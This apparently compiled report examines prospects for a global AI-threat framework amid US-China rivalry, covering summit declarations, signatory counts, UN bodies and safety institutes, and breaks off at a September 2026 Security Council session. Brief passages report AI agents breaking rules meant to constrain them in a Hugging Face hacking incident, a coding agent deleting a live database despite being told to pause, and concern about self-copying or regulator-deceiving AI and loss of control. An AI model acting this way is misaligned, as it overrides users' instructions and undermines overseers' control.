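# Prospects for a global framework against serious AI threats while China, Europe and the United States compete

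## What a global framework on AI threats would be

A global framework on AI threats would be a set of agreed rules for the gravest harms that artificial intelligence could cause, with a body or procedure to apply and revise them. It could be legally binding or not. No such framework exists. Governments have instead signed declarations, which express political support but carry no legal obligations or penalties. The best known came from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, and was signed by China and India as well as the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

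World leaders hoped to develop a "global framework" at that summit, according to Newsweek's *China Joins West To Talk AI Rules Amid Tech Rivalry*, and China's agreement to a common pledge was rare. But China was also integrating AI into its armed forces, and the United States accused it of forcing foreign companies to hand over technology, which China denied. Some people conclude that joint signatures by rivals can grow into a framework, while others conclude that the race among China, Europe and the United States will prevent one.

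Signatures probably make later agreement somewhat easier, and rivalry probably makes it slower. These claims conflict only in their strong forms. *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a 2025 paper, takes a strong sceptical position, arguing that a treaty limiting AI capabilities would fail because no world authority can force a state to comply and compliance is harder to check for AI than for biological or chemical weapons. This argument depends more on the lack of enforcement than on rivalry, so it could hold even if nobody were racing to develop AI.

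### Frontier models and compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, write computer code and answer questions in chemistry. The frontier moves as the technology improves. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) ties the term to AI that matches or exceeds "today's most advanced models". The Chinese-led World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), to which foreign experts contributed, likewise sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. Rules written for one year's frontier will fit badly a few years later, so a framework needs a procedure for changing its rules and somebody with the authority to use it.

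Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Developers train a model by feeding it an immense number of examples, and a program adjusts the strength of the model's internal connections when the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts that began with the Bletchley summit, reports that the first stage of training takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few countries have companies with the money, chips and engineers this requires. The United States also restricts chip sales to China through export controls, which are national rules on what its companies may sell abroad.

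A limit on frontier training would therefore need the consent of only a handful of governments, though any one of them could undermine it by staying out. Developers who follow the leaders also face a lower barrier to entry. They can use "distillation", which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, and some have done so with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation cannot advance the frontier by itself because it needs an existing model to copy, but it spreads capabilities to people who could never have paid to develop the original.

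### Serious threats, and the ones that cross borders

Serious AI threats are harms from AI on a national or global scale. Large cyberattacks are the best documented type. Criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations, and in one competition an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. AI's help with building biological weapons is harder to measure. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons, though the tests did not prove that they would.

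Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, but it used evidence published before December 2025. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the OpenAI agents behind a later hacking incident at the AI company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. The incident is a concrete warning, though far less serious than a loss of control.

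In one example of the risk of military escalation, a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the United States and China in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

Many real AI harms are not serious in this sense. In July 2025 an agent on an online coding platform deleted a company's live database, although the user had asked it to pause changes to the code. Before Ireland's presidential election that year, a deepfake video falsely showed that the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. The World Internet Conference cites both cases, and in each the platform could act on its own. The coding platform separated its test databases from its live ones, and the platform hosting the video took it down.

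*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) defines cross-border AI harms as those whose impacts, scale or causal chains extend beyond the territory of a single state. For serious threats, the causal chain matters most. A country may regulate its own laboratories strictly and still suffer an epidemic from a pathogen that someone designed with a model released elsewhere. If the developer published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall it. Military escalation always involves at least two states. Whether a cyberattack crosses borders depends on who launches it and what the target is connected to. National rules can also fail to prevent harm that stays within the country, because users can reach foreign AI products. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) concluded that national regulation may be ineffective for managing AI risks even within the state that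 adopts it.

### The steps from a declaration to a framework

Six steps lead from a declaration to an enforceable framework. Each step requires a government to provide something it could withhold at the previous one.

| Step | What governments do | What is newly demanded of a state |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Agree on names and categories for the risks | To admit in public that the risks exist |
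| Shared facts | Support a common scientific assessment | To live with findings that it did not write |
| Reporting duties | Tell each other about incidents and dangerous capabilities | To give up some secrecy, and to make its own companies talk |
| Limits | Cap or ban certain development or use | To forgo something that it could do and may want to do |
| Verification | Let others check that they keep the limits | To open data centres, chips or records to outsiders |
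| Enforcement | Accept consequences for a breach | To give up the last word on its own conduct |

Agreeing on shared terms is the easiest step, but the later steps depend on it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) proposes common risk categories modelled on the international scale for rating nuclear accidents. Without common categories, officials in Beijing and Washington could read the same incident report and disagree about whether the incident was serious. Governments already have a partial set of shared facts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, while its writers kept full discretion over the content. The report makes no policy recommendations, which is probably one reason governments with opposed policies could support it.

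Reporting duties are the first difficult part of a framework, even within countries. The World Internet Conference examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Governments cannot tell other countries about incidents that companies have not reported to them. Secrecy is a further problem between rivals. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal systems have become. Each could then judge whether the other was approaching something catastrophically dangerous, and both would gain practice for later verification. But the information would also show each country how far ahead or behind it was, and which sites to attack in a war.

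Unlike the measures described so far, limits take options away from states. The regime described in *The Closing Window* includes thresholds on training compute, the consolidation of hardware and restrictions on research. A state shows restraint when it accepts a limit that its rival might not accept. It is unlikely to do so without a way to know what its rival is doing, so limits and verification (the means by which one party checks that another keeps an agreement) have to be introduced at about the same time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) distinguishes two arrangements. Two states could negotiate specific commitments and check each other, or many states could create a body with authority to inspect all of them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The World Internet Conference calls for coordinated checks on whether safety commitments are carried out, but the five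 areas of cooperation in its summary include no ceiling on development and no penalty.

Under the definition given at the start, reporting duties could amount to a framework if a body received the reports and could revise the rules, but shared terminology and facts alone would not. Such a framework would be minimal, though useful for warning and learning. A framework that could stop a dangerous project would also need limits, and would be a much greater achievement.

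A binding agreement is a treaty or similar instrument that creates obligations under international law, but it can be binding and still require little on serious threats. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, as the only binding international treaty on AI. Yet the eight jurisdictions in that study that negotiated or signed the convention took on no obligation aimed at general-purpose AI. Signatures alone do not bring the convention into force. It needs five ratifications, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and it was still non-binding in March 2026, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026).

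States that take one step may not take the next. *The Closing Window* gives the optimistic view that exchanging information builds the diplomatic foundation for verification. War on the Rocks raises the possibility that negotiating voluntary measures instead becomes an end in itself and crowds out the security benefits the measures were meant to bring.

### Race and dominance

Companies compete in AI as they do in cars or medicines, and the runner-up in such a market can still profit handsomely. Competition becomes a race when each side speeds up because it fears that another will get ahead. This fear can do damage even when everyone would prefer to be careful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that institutions may favour stronger safeguards and still fear losing an advantage to others that proceed more quickly. Rendall and colleagues add that unsafe development is faster and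 easier than safe development, and that racing encourages secrecy, which works against reporting duties.

How much a state would risk by accepting limits depends on whether the winner would gain dominance, meaning a lead in AI large enough to give lasting economic or military advantage over rivals, or only a temporary lead that others could close. Those who expect dominance usually have in mind an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI research, the improved systems speed it up further, and the leading country pulls permanently ahead. Some analysts instead expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, and the spread of capabilities through distillation also suggests that a lead would be temporary. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability.

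If leads in AI are temporary, a state that keeps an agreement while its rival cheats falls some months or years behind. But if one breach could bring permanent dominance, hardly any inspection system would be good enough. Governments will act on whichever they believe, whether or not they are right.

Sources disagree about whether a race is under way. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who also co-led the World Internet Conference report, as saying that American-linked actors have built and promoted almost all of that story. War on the Rocks, by contrast, describes fierce competition on both sides and points to a Chinese five-year plan that makes AI a central component. Europe hardly figures in this dispute, since Rendall and colleagues presume that any race would be between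 the United States and China.

### Evidence about an agreement that does not exist

No global framework exists yet, so all the evidence about one is indirect. The texts governments have signed show what rivals are willing to say together. Their conduct and the institutions they fund are a better guide to what they will do, but only under present conditions, which a bad accident could change quickly. Formal models of a race show what follows from the gains and losses the modeller assumes. Experiments and policy exercises put people in situations that resemble a negotiation, without a country's security at stake. Earlier treaties involved real states and weapons, though warheads are easier to count than computer programs. Technical studies can establish that inspectors could detect a hidden training run, but not whether any government would let the inspectors in.

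Expert surveys also go out of date. A 2023 survey of 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have fallen quickly since, and many people now expect this within a decade.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early and leave their societies exposed if they wait. If they wait for conclusive evidence, a global framework may no longer be possible. *The Closing Window* lists developments that could make restraint infeasible, including a loss of control over hardware and compute thresholds becoming less reliable for telling dangerous training from harmless training.

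## What China and India have both signed

After the first summit, at Bletchley, governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. China and India both signed the declarations from Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi. Seoul produced two texts, of which India signed one and China signed neither. Declarations create no legal duties, so the last column of the table gives only what the signatories said they would do.

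| Text | China | India | US | UK | EU | On serious threats | What signatories undertook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Possible "catastrophic" harm from misuse or problems of control | To cooperate on research and policy |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | A "particular responsibility" of frontier developers | To support safety institutes and links between them |
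| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Risks that would be unacceptable without safeguards | To work towards shared risk thresholds |
| Paris Statement, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Only risks to the integrity of information | To continue discussions, mainly at the UN |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Potential security aspects" | Nothing specific; it lists voluntary initiatives |

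Leaders and ministers met on different days in Seoul, so they issued separate texts. The leaders were a small group, and the annex to their declaration, the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), lists ten countries and the EU. The ministers' text, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), opens with the names of the EU and 27 countries, including India.

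### From "catastrophic" harm to "security aspects"

The governments at Bletchley saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable AI models. The text published by the UK government shows that they were concerned about both misuse and "unintended issues of control", especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Their commitments were much weaker than this warning. They resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on the risks, which a government could do just by attending meetings, and accepted that national approaches might differ. Even so, the United States and China had both acknowledged in writing that AI could cause a catastrophe by accident, and this acknowledgement is the first of the six steps towards an enforceable framework.

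At the Seoul summit, ministers committed to identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be unacceptable without safeguards, and to developing compatible safety tests, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*. This came closest to a later step, because an agreed threshold could have become the basis for a limit, but China did not sign. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) interprets China's absence from the Seoul intergovernmental statement as a sign that the Bletchley consensus had limits, though it notes that Zhipu AI, a major Chinese developer, joined the safety pledges that companies made there.

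The wording became much weaker in Paris. The signatories commended Bletchley and Seoul, but the only specific danger they undertook to address was AI's effect on the integrity of information. The text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) does not contain the words "catastrophic", "misuse" or "frontier". The think tank CSIS concluded in *France's AI Action Summit* that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. That slightly overstates the change, because the statement has a paragraph on trust and safety, but that paragraph gives governments little to act on. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious.

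The New Delhi declaration softened the language further. At Bletchley, governments had called a deeper understanding of the risks "especially urgent", while in New Delhi they noted that a deeper understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The final text, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published, uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", "harm" or "safety". Dawn's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reported criticism that the declaration was too generic to protect the public.

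The security paragraph, including these qualifications, was already in its final form in a revised draft dated 10 February. The Council's secretariat sent that draft to EU delegations as the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). The later changes were small corrections of language, even though, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026), the declaration emerged late on a Saturday, a day after observers had expected it.

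Of Bletchley's 29 original signatories, all except Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi text, which now has 92. The increase therefore doesn't show that governments weakened the content to gain signatures. China and India accepted the strong wording in 2023 and the weak wording in 2026, so the texts give no reason to think that either of them demanded the change. The hosts probably had more influence on it. According to CSIS, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, wanted to convey optimism about AI rather than focus on safety and risk management, and India made adoption and development the themes of its summit. The position of the United States had also changed.

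Scientists from China and the West have gone further than their governments. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes a statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings, which warns of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". The statement, issued in Beijing in 2024, also drew red lines, including against AI systems that copy themselves without human approval or deceive regulators. At an earlier meeting, in 2023, participants called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. These statements show that Chinese and Western experts can agree on the subject, but the scientists could not commit any government to their positions.

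### How many governments signed

Reported totals of signatories to the New Delhi declaration differ because journalists counted on different days and some counted only countries. On 21 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced that 86 countries and two international organisations had signed, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Dawn reported the 86 countries, while Fortune reported all 88 signatories. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit, bringing the total to 91, according to Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026). That total includes the two organisations, although the headline calls all 91 signatories nations.

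Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives another figure, 89 countries and the EU. This is consistent with a total of 91 if it leaves out the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The best current figure comes from the official list, which now has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the Fund. One more country must therefore have joined after the total reached 91, but the list is alphabetical and undated, so it does not show which one.

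Counts of the Paris signatories also differ. The Canadian list has 60 entries (58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission), CSIS counted 61, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives 63. The French presidency had said that more countries could still sign. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024.

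The high number of endorsements in New Delhi mainly reflects how little the text demanded. Russia and Ukraine, which were at war with each other, both endorsed it, and so did Iran, Israel and the United States.

### Why the United States refused Paris and signed New Delhi

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom immediately explained its refusal to sign the Paris declaration, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). CSIS says that the Americans reportedly objected to its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The declaration contained many passages on these themes. It reaffirmed a commitment to start a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an international scientific panel, both under the UN, and listed gender equality and linguistic diversity among the questions that governments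 should consider together. Nover (2025), in *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*, reported that the American vice president put innovation above regulation and international accords in his summit speech.

Nearly all of this was gone a year later. The New Delhi text does not mention the UN or use the word "governance". Most of it concerns the wide adoption of AI, which suited an American government that wanted to sell the technology. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said in his speech at the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He criticised the UN's Global Dialogue for maintaining an atmosphere of fear. He then announced finance for developing countries that import American AI, a programme to include their companies in American export packages, and a corps of volunteers to help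 them use the technology.

Kratsios's speech was therefore compatible with his government's signature, because the United States rejected governance and the text it endorsed contains none. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) takes the endorsement as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation even while it opposes binding rules and new international bodies. That is plausible, but the endorsement is weak evidence for it because the text required no cooperation that Washington did not already want. Kratsios also advised countries against joining "purely symbolic" efforts, and that description fits the declaration fairly well, though his government went on to endorse it.

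Britain's position is harder to explain. CSIS reports that a British spokesperson told the Financial Times the Paris statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. The payments news site PYMNTS cited a British government source who complained about specific language that Britain could not amend. Yet Britain endorsed the New Delhi text, which has even less on global governance and national security. Perhaps the American refusal to sign in Paris made it easier for Britain to refuse too, while refusing alone in New Delhi would have been awkward. If so, a government's decision to sign can depend as much on who else is signing as on the wording.

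The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all delegations had voted to endorse the Paris statement by 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

### What India and China gain from signing

Governments seldom publish their reasons for signing a declaration, so India's and China's have to be inferred mainly from what their officials emphasise and what each country gains from the texts.

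India wants access to AI. After its preamble, the New Delhi text begins with the need to make AI resources affordable and available to all countries. *The world adopted the New Delhi AI Declaration* (2026), published in India's official magazine, New India Samachar, similarly presents the declaration as an advance for "AI for All", based on equity, access and global cooperation. India has reason to worry about access, because the previous American administration's rules on AI exports put partner countries such as India in what Kratsios called a "supposed second tier". President Trump repealed those rules, but a later president could write new ones.

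To use AI for development, India needs access to foreign suppliers and investors. Brookings describes an Indian strategy of using the country's existing digital public services to apply AI across 22 languages, without trying to build every chip, data centre and model at home. The summit attracted more than $250 billion in corporate investment commitments, according to Deccan Chronicle. A text full of warnings about dangerous models would have suited that event less well.

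India also wants to remain independent of both Washington and Beijing. Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute told NBC News (*India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*) that India rejects the idea of AI as a race between the United States and China more confidently than any other country. That is an outsider's interpretation, but it fits what India has signed. India signed with Western governments in Seoul when China did not, and with China and the EU in Paris when the United States did not.

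India has also signed texts with China that no Western government has signed. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, met in Rio de Janeiro and issued a statement on the global governance of AI. It gave the UN the central role and stressed the needs of developing countries. In September 2025 the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China, India, Russia and Pakistan, adopted the Tianjin Declaration, which affirms that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI. These texts show that China and India can agree that nobody should shut them out of AI, but not that they would agree to restrain themselves.

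China's first reason for signing is to have a say in the rules. According to PYMNTS, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing said in Paris that China was willing to work with other nations on AI security, and spoke of a "community with a shared future for mankind". Siddiqui and colleagues quote a Chinese regulation's commitment to international cooperation "in an equal and mutually beneficial way", and note that China co-sponsored an American-led UN resolution on AI in 2024. China may also gain from appearing cooperative when the United States does not, and in Paris it gave up very little for that advantage.

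China's second reason is its opposition to what it regards as technology denial. In October 2023, shortly before Bletchley, it published a Global AI Governance Initiative that objected to technological monopolies and to unilateral measures that obstruct other countries' AI development. The obvious target was American export controls on chips. China got only part of what it wanted at New Delhi. Participants took note of a charter to promote access to basic AI resources "while respecting national laws". Those laws include American export controls, so both China and the United States could cite this wording in support of their positions.

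### Common ground in domestic documents

If declarations are so easy to sign, the documents that governments and companies write at home may be a better guide to their views. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 of these documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They left out international declarations because they wanted to see how each country sets out its priorities for a domestic audience. Researchers fluent in both languages read the documents line by line, extracted 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or type of governance discussed. Two of the researchers then independently judged whether the overlap on each subject was strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements by discussion.

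They found strong overlap on two risks, poor reliability and too little transparency for users. They also found strong overlap on using AI to improve safety and on consulting companies, experts and the public. These are mostly matters of product quality and good administration. Overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, model evaluations and licensing, and weak on privacy, risk assessments, information disclosure and liability. The weak overlap on disclosure is discouraging for any plan to have the two countries report incidents to each other.

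Shared language about dangerous capabilities can hide large differences in meaning. American documents discuss chemical and biological weapons in terms of how much AI adds to what an attacker could already do. A Chinese state-linked institute also tests models for hazardous chemicals, but it put them under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. Such a test checks whether a model produces forbidden text, not whether the model would make a weapon easier to build. A Chinese standards committee mentioned chemical and biological weapons in one version of its safety standard in 2024, then removed the reference from a later draft. Chinese documents also show some concern about AI systems that copy themselves or evade human control, but American documents discussed this far more often.

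The study's American evidence is badly out of date. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024, and 161 of the 189 American passages come from the federal executive, many of them from President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which the Trump administration has since rescinded. The two samples also come from different kinds of sources, with companies writing nearly half of the Chinese passages but only about 12% of the American ones. The researchers did not calculate a formal measure of agreement between coders. They acknowledge most of these weaknesses, and argue that some American policies have continued under both parties, including work on international standards, chip controls and a limited willingness to negotiate with China.

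The researchers' most durable finding may be that both countries want to prevent the theft of model weights. The researchers recommend official talks on keeping advanced AI away from non-state actors and on which capabilities to test for. Cooperation against thieves and terrorists would not require either country to restrain itself, so it is a more promising subject for a first agreement.

### The military summits

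Military AI is a harder test of countries' willingness to sign. The civilian summits leave it out. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces a note in the Paris statement that limits the statement to civil uses, in line with the earlier summits. A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), met in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

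Support from the major powers has declined from one meeting to the next. The United States and China both endorsed the call to action from The Hague. The United States also endorsed the blueprint from Seoul, but China did not. Neither endorsed the text from A Coruña. India has not endorsed any of the three. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, a Reuters report published in Dawn, omits China from the endorsers at both of the first two meetings, which is correct only for Seoul.

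The number of endorsements also fell. In late February, RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, counted more than 50 for The Hague, more than 60 for Seoul and 40 for A Coruña. Only 35 of the 85 countries present at A Coruña had signed on the day. The list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) has since grown to 45, including Britain, Pakistan and 22 of the EU's 27 members. RSIS thought it unclear whether there would be another summit.

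The A Coruña text (REAIM, 2026) made modest demands. Its 20 principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. States would share information about their oversight arrangements only "where consistent with national security". The text opens by recognising that responsible military AI can contribute to peace and help to protect civilians. A government could have endorsed all this and continued an active military AI programme, as Britain presumably intends to do.

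India refused even though Pakistan, its main regional rival, endorsed the text, so Pakistani reluctance cannot explain the refusal. India has also stayed outside the main nuclear treaties, and it may be unwilling to accept even non-binding language that others could later turn into an obligation. The United States and China also refused, but both accept some restraint on military AI. Siddiqui and colleagues point to their earlier bilateral agreement that AI should not control decisions about nuclear weapons. Both may prefer a bilateral understanding, in which each can see what the other gives up, to general principles drafted by a large group of countries.

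China, India and the United States all endorsed the New Delhi text about two weeks after they did not endorse the military principles at the A Coruña summit. Both texts were voluntary, so fear of a legal duty cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that the military principles touched on capabilities these governments want to develop freely, while the New Delhi text did not. Joint signatures are good evidence that rivals will meet and agree on shared terms, which at Bletchley included catastrophic harm. But they provide little evidence that China and India would accept a limit, because none of the summit declarations that both have signed contains one.

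## What institutions followed the declarations

If joint declarations can lead to a framework, they should by now have produced bodies that could collect reports, set rules or revise them. Governments have created several since the Bletchley summit, but none of the six most relevant here can order a state to do anything.

| Body | Origin | Participants | China | India | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
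| International AI Safety Report | Bletchley summit, 2023 | More than 100 experts, with advisers from over 30 governments and organisations | Yes | Yes | Summarising the evidence on risks |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Seoul summit, 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at its founding | No | No | Comparing tests of AI models |
| UN scientific panel | General Assembly, 2025 | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Individual experts | Individual experts | Annual scientific reports |
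| UN Global Dialogue | General Assembly, 2025 | All UN members, with companies and other groups | Yes | Yes | Discussion without negotiation |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | Chinese proposal, 2025 | 38 signatories by November 2026 | Yes | Apparently not | Help for developing countries, technical standards |
| Pax Silica | American initiative, 2025 | 24 signatories by June 2026 | No | Yes | Securing supplies of chips and minerals |

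Only the first two came out of the AI summits. The others have separate origins and might well exist without the Bletchley Declaration, so they are weaker evidence that declarations lead to institutions.

### The safety report and the institute network

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. China and India nominated advisers. The report gives governments shared facts, but governments have no duty to act on its findings.

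Some lawmakers have used the report anyway. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a closed discussion among AI policy specialists in July. Participants said that the report's categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law and guide work on tracking risks there. California's law on reporting AI incidents also draws partly on the report. The claim about China is hard to check because the speakers were anonymous, and two countries can use the same categories while requiring very different things of their companies. Still, this is the best evidence that something the summits produced has affected government policy, and the effect came through domestic law rather than an international agreement.

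The summits also produced a network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test AI models and study their risks. Leaders had promised in Seoul to link these institutes, and the network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members compare methods and run joint tests, but the network cannot demand access to a model or stop its release. National institutes often depend on companies' consent too. The American institute, for example, tests models before release under agreements with five developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

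In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their own institutes. The new name describes a narrower purpose, the science of measuring what models can do, which probably makes it easier for an American government that rejects global governance to remain a member. But governments cannot determine from measurements alone how much capability is too much. They would have to decide that together, as ministers in Seoul had said they would.

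Neither China nor India was a founding member of the network. India announced its own safety institute in January 2025, and Chinese institutions formed a similar association the following month, so the network has possible partners in both countries. China's absence matters more because China has leading developers. Chinese officials would have little reason to accept a test for dangerous capabilities if American and British scientists had designed it without them.

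The G7, a group of large advanced economies, invites companies to report voluntarily on how they manage risks through its Hiroshima AI Process. The members updated the process in May 2026, but the texts their leaders adopted a month later at Évian, France, did not mention it.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN bodies include far more countries. Governments promised a scientific panel and a policy dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, which they adopted in 2024. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325 (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). The Paris summit statement had supported the plan, which predated it.

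The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) from the ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The General Assembly approved the members on 13 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and two countries abstaining. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so the American vote could not stop the appointments, but it put the United States on record against a body meant to supply all governments with shared facts. The following week the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which created no such body.

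The panel published its preliminary report shortly before the Dialogue met in July. It found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also found that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the report counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI and described governance as largely voluntary and concentrated in companies. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. The International AI Safety Report also avoids recommending policies. Governments have two scientific assessments with overlapping leadership, but no international body is responsible for turning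 either into rules.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance held its first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 UN members attended, but CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports 163 national delegations. More than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers. The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth, while the EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom.

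Before the session, the organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to develop and use AI themselves. Most other groups ranked safety first. The rankings are a rough guide to opinion because they reflect only those who chose to write in. The governments' choice is understandable, since most have no frontier developer to restrain, and Camelli and de Mooij cite an ITU finding that more than 150 countries have no major AI computing centres. Their ranking is little guide to what the United States or China would accept, but it suggests that a global framework will attract wide support only if it offers access to AI as well as protection from it.

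The Dialogue's mandate is weak by design. Resolution 79/325 made it a non-negotiating forum, and the UN gave it no new money from the regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and on staff from existing UN bodies. Camelli and de Mooij had hoped that governments would use the first two sessions to draw up a "roadmap" with annexes they could negotiate, including a common framework for testing frontier models. The Geneva session instead produced a co-chairs' summary. According to CADE, its recurring themes were unequal access to AI, capacity, human rights, children and international cooperation.

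The Dialogue will hold a second session in New York in May 2027, alongside a review of the Global Digital Compact. Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as annual, but participants in the July discussion noted that the General Assembly has so far authorised only this one further session. The panel has a three-year mandate, so unless governments extend the Dialogue, the scientists could still be writing reports after the forum meant to discuss them has closed. There is some demand for an extension, since more than 500 of the written submissions asked for the process to continue after July.

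One proposal from Geneva that could still lead to something practical is a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which Chatham House says would connect existing initiatives without creating a world regulator. Costa Rica suggested that countries aim for a minimum of compatibility among their rules by 2027, which could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and incident reports that other countries can use. This would be progress on the early steps towards a framework, but Chatham House expects the dialogue to work best among countries outside the main rivalry and says it cannot bind the United States or China.

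### The Security Council session of September 2026

The UN Security Council, unlike the General Assembly, can impose binding obligations on states, but China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto its decisions. The United Kingdom convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France convened a high-level meeting on 23 September 2026, the first to focus specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*.

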